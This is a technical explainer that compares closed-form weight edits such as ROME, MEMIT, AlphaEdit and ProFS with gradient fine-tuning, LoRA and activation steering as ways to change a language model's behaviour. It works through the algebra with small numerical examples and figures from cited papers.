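# Closed-form weight editing and gradient-based fine-tuning as ways to change a model's behaviour in a reusable checkpoint

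## Background: weights, activations and the places where a behaviour change can be stored

Closed-form weight editing and gradient-based fine-tuning both change a language model's behaviour permanently by changing its weights, the numbers that are set by training and determine how the model turns input text into output text. A closed-form edit computes new weights from an explicit formula, using measurements taken inside the network. Fine-tuning trains the existing weights further, in many small steps, on examples of the desired behaviour. Both methods produce a new checkpoint, a saved copy of all the model's weights that can be loaded, copied, served to users or trained further. Checkpoints are large; *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports a size of 350 gigabytes for the checkpoint of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights.

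You can also change a model's behaviour without changing its checkpoint, by putting an instruction in the prompt or by altering the model's internal state while it runs. These methods take less effort than a permanent change, and many closed-form edits start from a run-time intervention.

### Layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). Most of the model's weights are entries in matrices, each of which maps an input vector to an output vector by taking weighted sums. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 3) maps the input (4, 1) to the output (6, 3), since 1×4 + 2×1 = 6 and 0×4 + 3×1 = 3. Changing the 0 in that matrix to 1 makes the output (6, 7), but it also changes the output for every other input whose first number is not zero. The basic difficulty in changing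 behaviour through weights is that different inputs share the same weights, so a change made for one purpose also affects other inputs.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate attention blocks with MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in terms of a residual stream. Each token position has a vector that starts as the token's embedding (the vector the model looks up for that token), and every block adds its output to it. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs. Each block's output remains in the stream for later blocks unless one of them adds something that cancels it.

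An attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text. It forms a weighted mix of their vectors and passes the mix through an output matrix. An MLP block works on one position at a time: one matrix computes a large set of intermediate values, called neurons, from the stream, a non-linear function transforms each of them, and a second matrix, the down-projection, turns them back into a vector as wide as the stream. The equations that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give for the two blocks end in the same step, which in column notation is

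h′ = h + Wz

Here h is the stream before the block, z is the block's intermediate vector, and W is the attention output matrix or the MLP down-projection. Researchers say that these matrices "write" to the residual stream. The token embedding matrix also writes to it, but only once, at the start. Because W is applied last before the addition, editing it changes what the block adds to the stream but not the rest of the block's computation. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) limits its closed-form edits to the attention output and the down-projection for this reason. After the last block, another matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the next-token probabilities.

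### Gradient descent, fine-tuning and LoRA

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired one. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step the other way and then measures again:

new w = w − η × gradient

The factor η is the learning rate. Suppose a model has one weight, w = 1, which multiplies its input. Given the input 2, it outputs 2. If the desired output is 6, the squared error is 16. The gradient is −16, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 2.6. The output is then 5.2 and the squared error is 0.64. Fine-tuning a language model repeats this update for up to billions of weights at once, over many batches of examples. The final weights depend on the examples, the learning rate and when training stops.

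Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of a prompt x and a desired response y. The loss is the negative sum of log P(y_t | x, y_<t), where y_t is the response token at position t and y_<t stands for the tokens before it, so reducing the loss makes the desired response more probable. To make a model brief, one would train it on prompts paired with short answers. Preference training uses judgements about which of two responses is better. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as first training a separate reward model on human preferences, then optimising the language model to score highly on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preferences, without a reward model. All of these methods use gradients and produce ordinary weights.

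Full fine-tuning may change every weight, so each variant of a model takes up as much storage as the original. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced, freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains only a weight difference (the new weights minus the old ones) of a restricted form:

W = W₀ + BA

B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and the dimension they share is the rank. Suppose W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, the setting in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), A and B together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of that. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. Their product is a rank-one update, which adds a multiple of one output direction in proportion to the input's component along one input direction. Closed-form edits are often rank-one too, so low rank does not distinguish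 the two families. LoRA counts as fine-tuning because gradient descent finds A and B.

B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. After training, one can keep BA as a separate file or add it to W₀ and save the sum. The merged model runs as fast as the original. Hu and colleagues adapted only two attention matrices per layer of GPT-3, with rank 4, which cut the storage per variant from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred variants then need about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, compared with about 35 terabytes as full copies.

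### Steering vectors

An activation is a vector that the model computes while it runs, such as the residual stream at one layer and one token. Weights stay the same from one input to the next, whereas activations depend on the input. A steering vector is the mean activation on examples that show a behaviour minus the mean activation on examples that do not:

v = (1/n₊) Σ h(x₊) − (1/n₋) Σ h(x₋)

where n₊ and n₋ count the examples in the two sets. Suppose that the stream had only two dimensions, and that two questions with a request for a brief answer gave the activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), while the same questions with a request for a long answer gave (1, −3) and (3, −1). The means are (5, 2) and (2, −2), so v = (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by the length gives the behaviour direction d = (0.6, 0.8). Real models have thousands of dimensions, but the arithmetic is no different.

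Activation steering changes activations along such a direction while the model runs. The dot product of d with an activation measures how much of the direction the activation contains; for h = (1, 1) it is 1.4. The most common operation adds a fixed multiple of d. Adding 2d gives (2.2, 2.6) and raises the component to 3.4. A second operation removes the component, which leaves (0.16, −0.12). A third amplifies the component in proportion to its size, for example by half, from 1.4 to 2.1. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) points out that amplification cannot induce a feature that is absent. The activation (4, −3) has a component of zero along d, so amplification leaves it unchanged, while adding a fixed multiple of d would still move it along d. This limit matters for permanent edits because removal and amplification are the operations that Glass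 and colleagues build into the weight matrices.

The best-known method comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They took multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing the behaviour and one its opposite, appended each answer letter in turn, and recorded the activation at the letter. They averaged the differences between the paired activations to get the vector, then added it at every token after the user's prompt. Adding the vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) led a Llama 2 chat model to endorse a proposal to eat only dessert, while subtracting it led the model to advise against the proposal. The method needs only forward passes, not gradients. It took modestly less compute than fine-tuning at this scale. Producing a vector took under five minutes on one GPU, compared with ten minutes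 on two GPUs to fine-tune the 7-billion-weight model on 1,000 examples.

Glass and colleagues instead record activations at the last token of the user's turn, while Sun and colleagues average them over the tokens of answers that the model wrote. There are more elaborate ways to extract a direction, such as principal component analysis of the differences, but *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses the difference of means because it is simpler and well supported.

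Averaging the differences always produces a vector, but that vector may not represent anything meaningful. In the example above, both pairs differ by exactly (3, 4). In real data the differences vary, and *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that the more closely they agree in direction, the better the resulting vector steers. The two sets of prompts may also differ in unintended ways, and *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax and answer format among the differences that can affect the vector. This is an obvious concern for brevity, because prompts that ask for short answers usually contain an extra instruction, and the vector may partly encode the wording of that instruction.

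### Three places for one change

An operator who wants a model to answer more briefly can add an instruction to the prompt, modify the activations at run time, or modify the weights.

| Place | What the operator keeps | What every use requires | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text of the instruction | Putting the instruction in the context, where it takes up tokens | Leave the instruction out |
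| Activations | The vector, with its layer, strength and token positions | Software that intervenes while the model runs | Stop intervening |
| Weights | The new checkpoint, or the old one plus the weight difference | Nothing beyond loading the weights | Load the old checkpoint or subtract the difference |

A prompt is the easiest method to try, but its effect varies with phrasing, and whoever assembles the context can leave it out. Steering doesn't rely on an instruction in the text, but it complicates serving. Sun and colleagues note that fast inference systems assume a fixed sequence of computations, and steering departs from that sequence by intervening partway through. Steering requires an intervention for every prompt, though the intervention need not last for the whole answer. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered four models on five tasks and found that intervening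 only at the last token of the prompt often kept much of the effect and did less damage to general ability.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) report in *Steer Like the LLM* that steering often does worse than prompting. They attribute this to prompts acting strongly on some tokens and hardly at all on others, a pattern that common steering methods do not reproduce. Which of the two works better also depends on the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability that the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model assigned to the answer matching the target behaviour. For hallucination, it was 0.54 at baseline, 0.52 with a system prompt asking for the behaviour, 0.78 with the steering vector and 0.87 with both. For sycophancy, the prompt raised it from 0.63 to 0.67 and the vector lowered it to 0.60.

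A change in the weights can also work alongside a prompt. Glass and colleagues took 300 questions that invite long explanations and appended an instruction to be very brief. Five instruction-tuned models answered in 107.8 tokens on average. Amplifying a brevity direction in the models' weights lowered the average to 60.7 tokens with the same instruction.

Ostermann and colleagues recommend changing the weights when the new behaviour should be global and persistent, and steering when it should be temporary or depend on the context. They base this on earlier literature and call their own ratings indicative. They describe fine-tuning as hard to reverse, which is true for someone who has only the new checkpoint, but an operator who kept the old weights can reload them, and one who kept a LoRA difference can subtract it.

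### Facts, tendencies and skills

"Changing a model's behaviour" covers at least three different things, and the evidence about them comes from largely separate experiments.

Changing a fact means changing what the model answers to a particular question, such as who holds an office. Much of the closed-form literature began with this problem. It treats an MLP layer as an associative memory, in which the first matrix detects a pattern and the down-projection supplies the associated content, and rewrites the content for one pattern. An edit succeeds if the new answer also appears when someone rephrases the question and neighbouring facts stay the same. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) used a least-squares method to move invented dictionary entries from the prompt into the weights of Gemma 3, a small Google model. With 32 entries, the patched model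 answered 91% of questions correctly without the prompt, compared with 100% for the original model with it. Accuracy dropped significantly when the questions followed a different template from the one used to compute the patch, so what the weights stored was tied to the wording of the questions.

Changing a tendency, such as brevity, sycophancy or refusal, means changing how often or how strongly a model does something it can already do. Success is a matter of degree, measured by rates and averages over many prompts. Steering vectors suit tendencies because they are built from the average difference between cases where the model shows the behaviour and cases where it doesn't, so the model must already do both. Truthfulness fits this description less well, because making a model more inclined to state what it has learnt does not supply facts it is missing.

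Adding a skill means giving the model a procedure that it could not carry out before. A prompt offers a rough check. In another of their experiments Mazzawi and colleagues stored the instruction to multiply a list of numbers in the weights, and the patched model then scored 100% without being told what to do. The original model also scored 100% when it had the instruction, so the patch called up an ability that was already there. (The check works in one direction only, as a failed prompt does not prove that the ability is missing.)

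Results on teaching models skills conflict so far. In *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026), training on worked solutions gave high accuracy on spatial reasoning, while attempts to find an existing activation signal and strengthen or remove it with closed-form edits did not succeed. But in *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote addition into the weights of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and reached 100% on practice problems in all five official sessions. On a harder tracking task, it reached 100% in three of five. The papers differ in the skill tested and in how the edit was made, so the failure in the first may reflect the limits of searching for an existing signal more than the limits of writing weights in general.

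## What separates a closed-form edit from fine-tuning

Closed-form editing and fine-tuning overlap. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), on which many later closed-form edits build, runs gradient descent before applying its formula, and gradient descent on a suitable error converges to the same matrix that the formula gives. Distinguishing the two families requires working through the algebra of the edits to see which parts come from training.

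### A layer as a store of keys and values

ROME, introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), makes precise the view that an MLP block is an associative memory. The vector of neuron values that enters the down-projection W is a key k, and the output Wk is the value stored under that key. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention blocks.) If the matrix K has keys as its columns and V has the corresponding values, W stores the pairs to the extent that WK ≈ V. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) traces this reading to work by Anderson and Kohonen in 1972. Since any linear map can serve as such a store, the paper also applies ROME to several matrices in Mamba, a language model without the usual attention blocks.

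To change one association, Meng and colleagues look for a new matrix Ŵ that returns a new value v* for one key k* and otherwise fits the stored pairs as well as possible:

minimise ½‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

The double bars stand for the root of the sum of squared entries. The standard method for such a constraint introduces an unknown vector Λ, one number for each entry of the output, and sets the derivative to zero:

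ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Here ᵀ turns columns into rows. The old matrix solves the same problem without the constraint, so WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Subtracting this from the line above and writing C for KKᵀ gives the edit:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The weight difference is a rank-one update, a column multiplied by a row. The column Λ points along the missing output, v* − Wk*. The row (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ determines which inputs trigger that output. The denominator scales the product so that k* receives exactly the missing output.

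The stored values V, which nobody can list, have dropped out of the formula, so only C has to be estimated. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 key vectors that they recorded while the model processed Wikipedia articles, and the same estimate serves for every later edit to that layer. Their derivation assumes that W is the best possible store for some unknown set of pairs, but the formula holds without that assumption. If V is defined as whatever W currently returns for typical keys, so that V = WK, the same steps lead to the same result. The edit is then the one that changes the layer's outputs least on typical text while returning v* for k*.

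A layer with two inputs and two outputs whose matrix is the identity, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), returns every input unchanged. Suppose the key is (1, 0), the desired output is (1, 1), and C is also the identity. The layer currently returns (1, 0) for the key, so the missing output is (0, 1). In the formula, the row is (1, 0) and the denominator is 1, so the edit adds 1 to the matrix's lower-left entry. The new matrix has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). It returns (1, 1) for the key and still returns (0, 1) for the input (0, 1). But the input (1, 1) has a component along the key, so its output changes from (1, 1) to (1, 2).

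C can prevent that shift. Suppose the sample behind C contained the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) once each. Then C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), the row C⁻¹k* becomes (1, −1), and the new matrix has (1, 0) in both rows. The key still gives (1, 1), and so does the input (1, 1), as it did before the edit. The edit instead damages the output for (0, 1), which was not in the sample and now gives (0, 0). The formula protects the kinds of input that the sample contains by changing the outputs for other inputs instead.

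### How ROME obtains the key and the target

The formula uses k* and v*, which ROME computes in different ways. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME runs it on several texts that end in "Space Needle", each with a different random opening, and averages the neuron values at the last token of the name. That average is the key, k*, and computing it requires only forward passes.

The target v* is harder to find. It should make the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the block's output at that token. The answer depends on v* through all the later layers, so no formula gives v* directly. Meng and colleagues search for it with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, in at most 20 steps. One term of their loss falls as the probability of the new answer rises. The other penalises any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the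 Space Needle as a tower. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), which uses ROME in a synthetic study, describes the same optimisation of the value vector. The weights stay fixed during the search, and the formula then changes them in one operation. The whole edit takes about two seconds for GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights.

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit using a separate measurement they call causal tracing. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the correct answer, then restored internal states to their clean values and measured how much of the probability returned. Restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at the same token. The recovery from MLP outputs peaked in the middle layers, and they edited layer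 18.

### Many facts, and inputs that must not change

ROME edits one fact at a time and degrades over many edits. *K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) lists results for 1,000 edits to GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model. ROME's edits took hold in 68.2% of cases, compared with 99.7% for MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), a successor from the same research group.

MEMIT drops the exact constraint and balances two errors. Let K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and targets of all the new facts, and let K₀ hold keys from ordinary text:

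minimise ‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖(Ŵ − W)K₀‖²

The second term is the preservation term. It charges for every change in the layer's output on ordinary text, and the number λ sets the price. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Ŵ = W + RK₁ᵀ(λC₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where R = V₁ − WK₁ collects the missing outputs and C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ plays the part of C. The rank of the weight difference is at most the number of facts. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ the identity and λ = 1, the formula adds 0.5 to the lower-left entry instead of 1, and the key returns (1, 0.5). With λ = 0.1 it adds about 0.91. A batch edit of this kind therefore tends to fall short of its targets. MEMIT also divides the work among several neighbouring layers, each of which supplies a share of the missing output.

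AlphaEdit replaces the price with a prohibition. It computes a matrix P that keeps only the part of an input lying in directions that the preserved keys do not use, so that PK₀ = 0. Mathematicians call the set of these directions a null space. If every weight difference has the form ΔP, the layer's outputs for the preserved keys cannot change, and the preservation term disappears from the problem:

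minimise ‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖²

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, and it comes from the last term of the error, which keeps the weight difference small. (When a model has had earlier edits, the method adds a term that protects their keys too.) Suppose the preserved key in the example is (1, 1). The only free direction is then (1, −1), and ignoring the size penalty, the edit adds the row (1, −1), the same change that ROME made when (1, 1) was common in its sample. If (0, 1) also needed protection, no free direction would remain and the edit would be impossible. In a real layer, ordinary text uses nearly every direction a little, so AlphaEdit treats directions that are barely used as free, and the protection is approximate. AlphaEdit was designed for editing facts, but it has since been tried on behaviour as well.

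The same least-squares form can be used to edit image generators. *AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes Unified Concept Editing as a closed-form extension of ROME and MEMIT that erases or debiases several concepts at once. It edits the matrices through which the words of a prompt influence the image. To erase a concept, it can set the target to the old matrix's output for some other word, so both the target and the edit are calculated without gradient descent.

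### Gradient descent on the same error

Return to the example with the key (1, 0) and the desired output (1, 1), and let gradient descent minimise half the squared error, ½‖Wk* − v*‖². The gradient is

−(v* − Wk*)k*ᵀ

At the start, the gradient is minus the column (0, 1) times the row (1, 0), so only the lower-left entry changes. With a step size of 0.5, that entry goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Each step halves the output error and so cuts the squared error to a quarter. After ten steps the entry is within a thousandth of 1, and the matrix converges to the one the formula produced.

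When gradient descent trains on a single pair, every step is a column vector times the row k*ᵀ, and a sum of such steps has the same form. Descent therefore ends at the result of ROME's formula with the identity in place of C. With any other C, the formula generally gives a different result, because C contains information about ordinary text that the single-pair loss lacks. MEMIT's full error includes that information and is a quadratic function of the weights. If the matrix that MEMIT inverts is invertible, this error has a single minimum, and gradient descent with small enough steps converges to the matrix that MEMIT computes.

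One can also read the formula as a gradient step. The gradient of half the first term in MEMIT's error is −RK₁ᵀ. Ordinary gradient descent multiplies this gradient by a single learning rate, whereas MEMIT multiplies it by the matrix (λC₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹. The matrix sets a separate rate for each input direction and takes long steps only in directions where changing the weights has little effect on how the model handles ordinary text. This is Newton's method, which reaches the minimum of a quadratic error in one step.

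Kwon and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different problem. They look for the part of a trained matrix that serves one concept, such as cats in an image classifier. That part should reproduce the layer's outputs on pictures of cats and return nothing on other pictures. Least squares gives

W_cat = W Σ_cat (Σ_cat + Σ_rest)⁻¹

where each Σ is a matrix like C, measured on one set of pictures. (If the sum has no inverse, a pseudo-inverse takes its place.) Subtracting a multiple of W_cat from W erases the concept. They state that their solution corresponds to a natural-gradient update, which is a gradient step rescaled by a measure of how strongly the model's output distribution responds to each weight.

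Closed-form edits can also be made iterative, like fine-tuning. In *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025) divide ROME, MEMIT and a related method called PMET into two stages. The first finds the ideal internal state by gradient descent, and the second changes the weights to approximate it. Because the weight change may not reach that state, they repeat both stages. In the small example with λ = 1, repeated MEMIT writes set the entry to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, the same sequence that gradient descent produced. On GPT-2 XL with 1,000 facts, the share of facts for which the new answer became the most likely token rose from 79% after one round of MEMIT to 99.67% after four. On a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, however, a second round cut that share from 91.67% to 14.33% and ruined the model's predictions on ordinary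 text. Anyone iterating a closed-form edit must therefore decide when to stop, as in fine-tuning.

### Solver, objective, data and place

The solver alone does not separate closed-form editing from fine-tuning. The objective a method minimises, the data it uses and the place where it changes the network all help to distinguish the two, but none does so cleanly.

The difference between ROME and LoRA fine-tuning is one of degree. ROME's search trains an activation and no weights, but because ROME fixes the row C⁻¹k* in advance, choosing the target v* amounts to choosing the column Λ. The search therefore comes close to training a rank-one LoRA in which a formula supplies the row A and gradient descent finds the column B. In GPT-2 XL, that column has 1,600 entries, while the edited matrix has about 10 million. The correspondence is not exact because v* appears only at the last token of the subject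 during the search, whereas the finished weights act on every token whose neuron values have a component along the row.

Other methods also combine training with direct computation of the edit. Knowledge Editor and MEND, which Meng and colleagues used as baselines, train an auxiliary network to turn information about the gradient for a new fact into a weight change. After hours or days of training, the network produces an edit in about a tenth of a second, without iteration. Task vectors can be added or subtracted with a one-line formula, but each vector is the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, so its content comes from training. The same is true of contrastive weight steering, which subtracts one fine-tuned model's weights from another's. *Writing Weights or Training Them?* nevertheless groups arithmetic on weight differences with ROME as a targeted intervention,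 separate from gradient training. It also includes in this group patches designed by a language model, where neither a fixed formula nor gradient descent on the edited weights determines the change.

Closed-form edits have a formula because their objective is a squared error on one layer's output. That output is a linear function of the layer's weights, so the error is quadratic and can be minimised with algebra. The model's answers depend on the same weights through every later layer and a final conversion to probabilities, and no comparable formula gives the weights that make an answer likely. A closed-form edit therefore sets a target for the layer's output instead, which requires knowing which output produces the desired answers. ROME finds this target by gradient descent, Unified Concept Editing takes it from another word's output, and an edit built on a steering vector derives it from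 contrasting examples.

Meng and colleagues' comparison shows how much the objective matters. One of their baselines fine-tuned a single down-projection, the kind of matrix ROME edits, on the same statement that ROME received. Apart from the objective, only the layer differed. They tested 7,500 invented facts in GPT-2 XL. The table gives the share of cases in which the model assigned the right answer the higher probability after each edit. The right answer is the new one for the statement and its paraphrases, and the old one for neighbouring subjects.

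| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one matrix | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Plain fine-tuning spread the new answer to subjects that should have kept the old one. Limiting the weight changes reduced this, but the model then gave the new answer less often when the prompt was paraphrased. ROME balanced the two better, but its objective also differed from the baseline's, so the table compares objectives at least as much as solvers. ROME's objective includes ordinary text through C and a penalty for changing the subject's identity, whereas the fine-tuned baseline's loss contained only the new statement. Fine-tuning can include such terms too. Baghel and colleagues cite Gangadhar and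 Stratos (2024), who argue that fine-tuning on neighbouring facts along with the new one preserves those neighbours better than conventional editing does.

Closed-form editing and fine-tuning differ by degree in how they use data. A closed-form edit often needs few examples of the desired change, and ROME needs one statement. The edit also relies on a large sample of ordinary text, which enters only through the matrix C. The size of C doesn't depend on the number of texts, so an operator can measure it in forward passes and then discard the texts. Fine-tuning returns to its examples at every step and can respond to changes in the model's errors on them. But both methods can use the same pairs of good and bad responses, and fine-tuning can use a single example, as that baseline did.

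Closed-form editing and fine-tuning differ least in where they change the model, because gradient descent can train any matrix that a formula can edit. The location still affects the result, and the best location differs between methods. In the search over layers, fine-tuning did best at layer 1 of GPT-2 XL and layer 21 of GPT-J, whereas ROME did best in the middle layers. *Writing Weights or Training Them?* adds, from earlier literature, that the best layer to edit isn't always the one where causal analysis locates the information.

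Even when a formula gives every matrix in an edit, there are usually settings to tune. Kwon and colleagues multiply the part they subtract by a strength α, MEMIT has its λ, and nearly every method requires choosing which layers to edit. An operator who tries ten strengths and keeps the one that scores best on validation examples is fitting the model's behaviour to data, as fine-tuning does, but with one adjustable number instead of millions. This weak form of training cannot store much, but it can still overfit a small validation set.

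A single label therefore conveys less than a statement of what each stage contributed.

| Method | What gradient descent finds | What a formula supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing (erasing) | Nothing | The target outputs and the new weights |
| ROME | The target output | The row of the update and the new weights |
| MEMIT, AlphaEdit | One target per fact | The new weights for the whole batch |
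| MEND | The auxiliary network | The combination of its output with the old weights |
| Task vectors | The fine-tuned weights | The sum or difference of weights |
| LoRA | Both factors of the update | The merge with the original matrix |

The report's definition divides this table between MEMIT and MEND. For the methods above that line, a formula computes the weights from measured activations and targets, without any training to produce the weight change itself. The methods below it use training to produce either the change or the network that predicts it. This division is workable, but the targets used by the methods above the line may themselves come from gradient descent.

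### A projection edit and a step of preference training

The arguments so far concern least-squares edits to facts. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an edit to a tendency. The edit, ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), is designed to remove toxic language from a model without any gradient step. Uppaal, He and colleagues interpret it as a less noisy version of the first step of preference training with DPO.

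ProFS starts from pairs of texts, one toxic and one not. At each layer it records a vector for each text and subtracts the non-toxic vector from the toxic one. A steering vector would average these differences. ProFS stacks them as the rows of a matrix T instead. It first removes from every row the component along μ, the mean of the non-toxic vectors, because that direction mostly encodes punctuation and other frequent tokens. Then it applies a singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which the rows are largest, and keeps the top k of them, v₁ to v_k. The matrix P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_kv_kᵀ extracts the part of a vector that lies along these directions, and the edit removes that part from everything the MLP block writes:

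W_new = (I − P)W

The edited matrix is the closest one to the original matrix W among all matrices whose outputs have no component along the chosen directions. The result is an ordinary checkpoint of the same shape. Uppaal and colleagues set k, the number of directions removed, to 2 for GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, and to 10 for four models with 6 to 7 billion weights. They chose k with a statistical estimate followed by cross-validation, so this edit also has a tuned setting.

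The link to DPO runs through a simplified model in which a single matrix W turns a hidden state x into scores, and the score of token y is w_yᵀWx, where w_y is the output vector of that token. DPO raises the probability of the preferred text and lowers that of the other. At the first step, by their calculation, its gradient is (up to sign and scale) an average over pairs of

w_tox x_toxᵀ − w_non x_nonᵀ

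Uppaal and colleagues then assume that a hidden state is a sum of parts. The hidden states of both texts in a pair contain some multiple of μ, the same context component and some noise. The toxic text's hidden state also contains Bf, a combination of a few toxic directions, the columns of B. Substituting these sums into the gradient gives a term containing B, plus terms for μ, context and noise. Averaging over many pairs gradually reduces the noise. ProFS cancels the shared context by subtraction, removes μ explicitly and estimates the toxic directions with the decomposition, which is why they describe it as a denoised DPO step.

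The derivation has gaps. It drops the normalising factor that turns scores into probabilities, because the factor supposedly cancels between the two texts. It cancels only if both hidden states are equal, and then the difference between them, which ProFS depends on, is zero. The toxic directions in the simplified gradient also belong to the input x, whereas ProFS removes them from the output of W. Finally, the assumption of a shared context is doubtful for these data, since the two texts in a pair have the same opening but continue differently.

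Direct measurements give the claim better support. Uppaal and colleagues computed the first DPO gradient for GPT-2's MLP matrices and measured how much of it lies in the subspace that ProFS found. The share was well above that for a random matrix. It grew in later layers and with more preference pairs, which fits the idea that DPO needs many examples to average out noise. The two methods also changed token probabilities in similar ways from layer to layer. They therefore seem to act on some of the same directions, at least at DPO's first step. A full DPO run takes many steps, and its later gradients depend on earlier updates.

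In GPT-2 medium, ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO with far fewer preference pairs. The toxicity figures below are a classifier's scores for the model's continuations of prompts known to provoke toxic text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Lower is better for both toxicity and perplexity.

| Training pairs | DPO: toxicity | DPO: perplexity | ProFS: toxicity | ProFS: perplexity |
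|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 48.00% | 29.70 | 48.00% | 29.70 |
| 50 | 47.38% | 29.75 | 30.64% | 31.37 |
| 500 | 37.61% | 29.78 | 26.83% | 32.50 |
| 500, half with labels swapped | 51.40% | 29.95 | 28.15% | 31.96 |

With 500 pairs, the edit took 16 seconds on one GPU and DPO took 187. ProFS had the stronger effect but made predictions on ordinary text somewhat worse, while DPO left them almost unchanged, so part of the gap may reflect a more aggressive setting. The edit's results also depended on details that the formula does not determine. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped the removal of μ, toxicity fell to 9.91%, but perplexity rose to 94.89 and the model's output became nonsense. Editing layers 1 to 10 instead of 15 to 24 raised toxicity to 74.63%. In a broader test, they applied ProFS and DPO to Mistral, a 7-billion-weight model, using 500 pairs about helpful and harmless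 answers. A language model acting as judge preferred the ProFS version to the original in 78.2% of comparisons, against 74.1% for the DPO version.

The last row of the table shows a limit of the analogy with DPO. Swapping the labels of a pair reverses the sign of its row in T, but this has no effect on the decomposition, which depends on T only through TᵀT, a sum in which each row is multiplied by itself. Uppaal and colleagues correctly present this as robustness to wrong labels, but it also means that ProFS barely uses the labels. If someone swapped all of them, DPO would train the model towards toxicity, while ProFS would remove almost the same directions as before. This is because ProFS finds only the axis along which the two responses differ, whereas DPO's objective specifies which response is better. Deleting the axis works for toxicity because a model can do without it. An operator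 who wants shorter or more cautious answers also has to choose a sign and a strength.

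## Turning a behaviour direction into a weight change

ProFS deletes directions from what a layer writes, so it can remove a tendency but cannot strengthen one or cut it by half. One extra number gives an operator those options. For a behaviour direction d, which has length one, and a matrix W that writes to the residual stream, the edit is

W′ = W + a d(dᵀW)

Positive values of a amplify the behaviour and negative values suppress it. Setting a = −1 removes the component along d from the matrix's output, as ProFS does when it removes a single direction.

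### Scaling what a matrix writes along the direction

The row dᵀW shows how much each input entry adds to the output's component along d. The weight difference is the column d multiplied by this row, so it is a rank-one update. The row comes from W, and data affect the update only through d, whereas in ROME the row depended on a key and a large sample of ordinary text.

For an input z, the layer returns o = Wz, and run-time scaling turns o into o + a d(dᵀo). Putting Wz in place of o gives

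Wz + a d(dᵀWz) = (W + a ddᵀW)z = W′z

The edited matrix therefore gives exactly the same output as run-time scaling, because both steps are linear and can be multiplied together in advance.

Let W be the identity, d = (0.6, 0.8) and a = −0.5. The new matrix has rows (0.82, −0.24) and (−0.24, 0.68). The input (1, 2) has a component of 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 along d. The new matrix maps this input to (0.34, 1.12), whose component along d is 0.204 + 0.896 = 1.1, half the original. The part of the input perpendicular to d stays the same.

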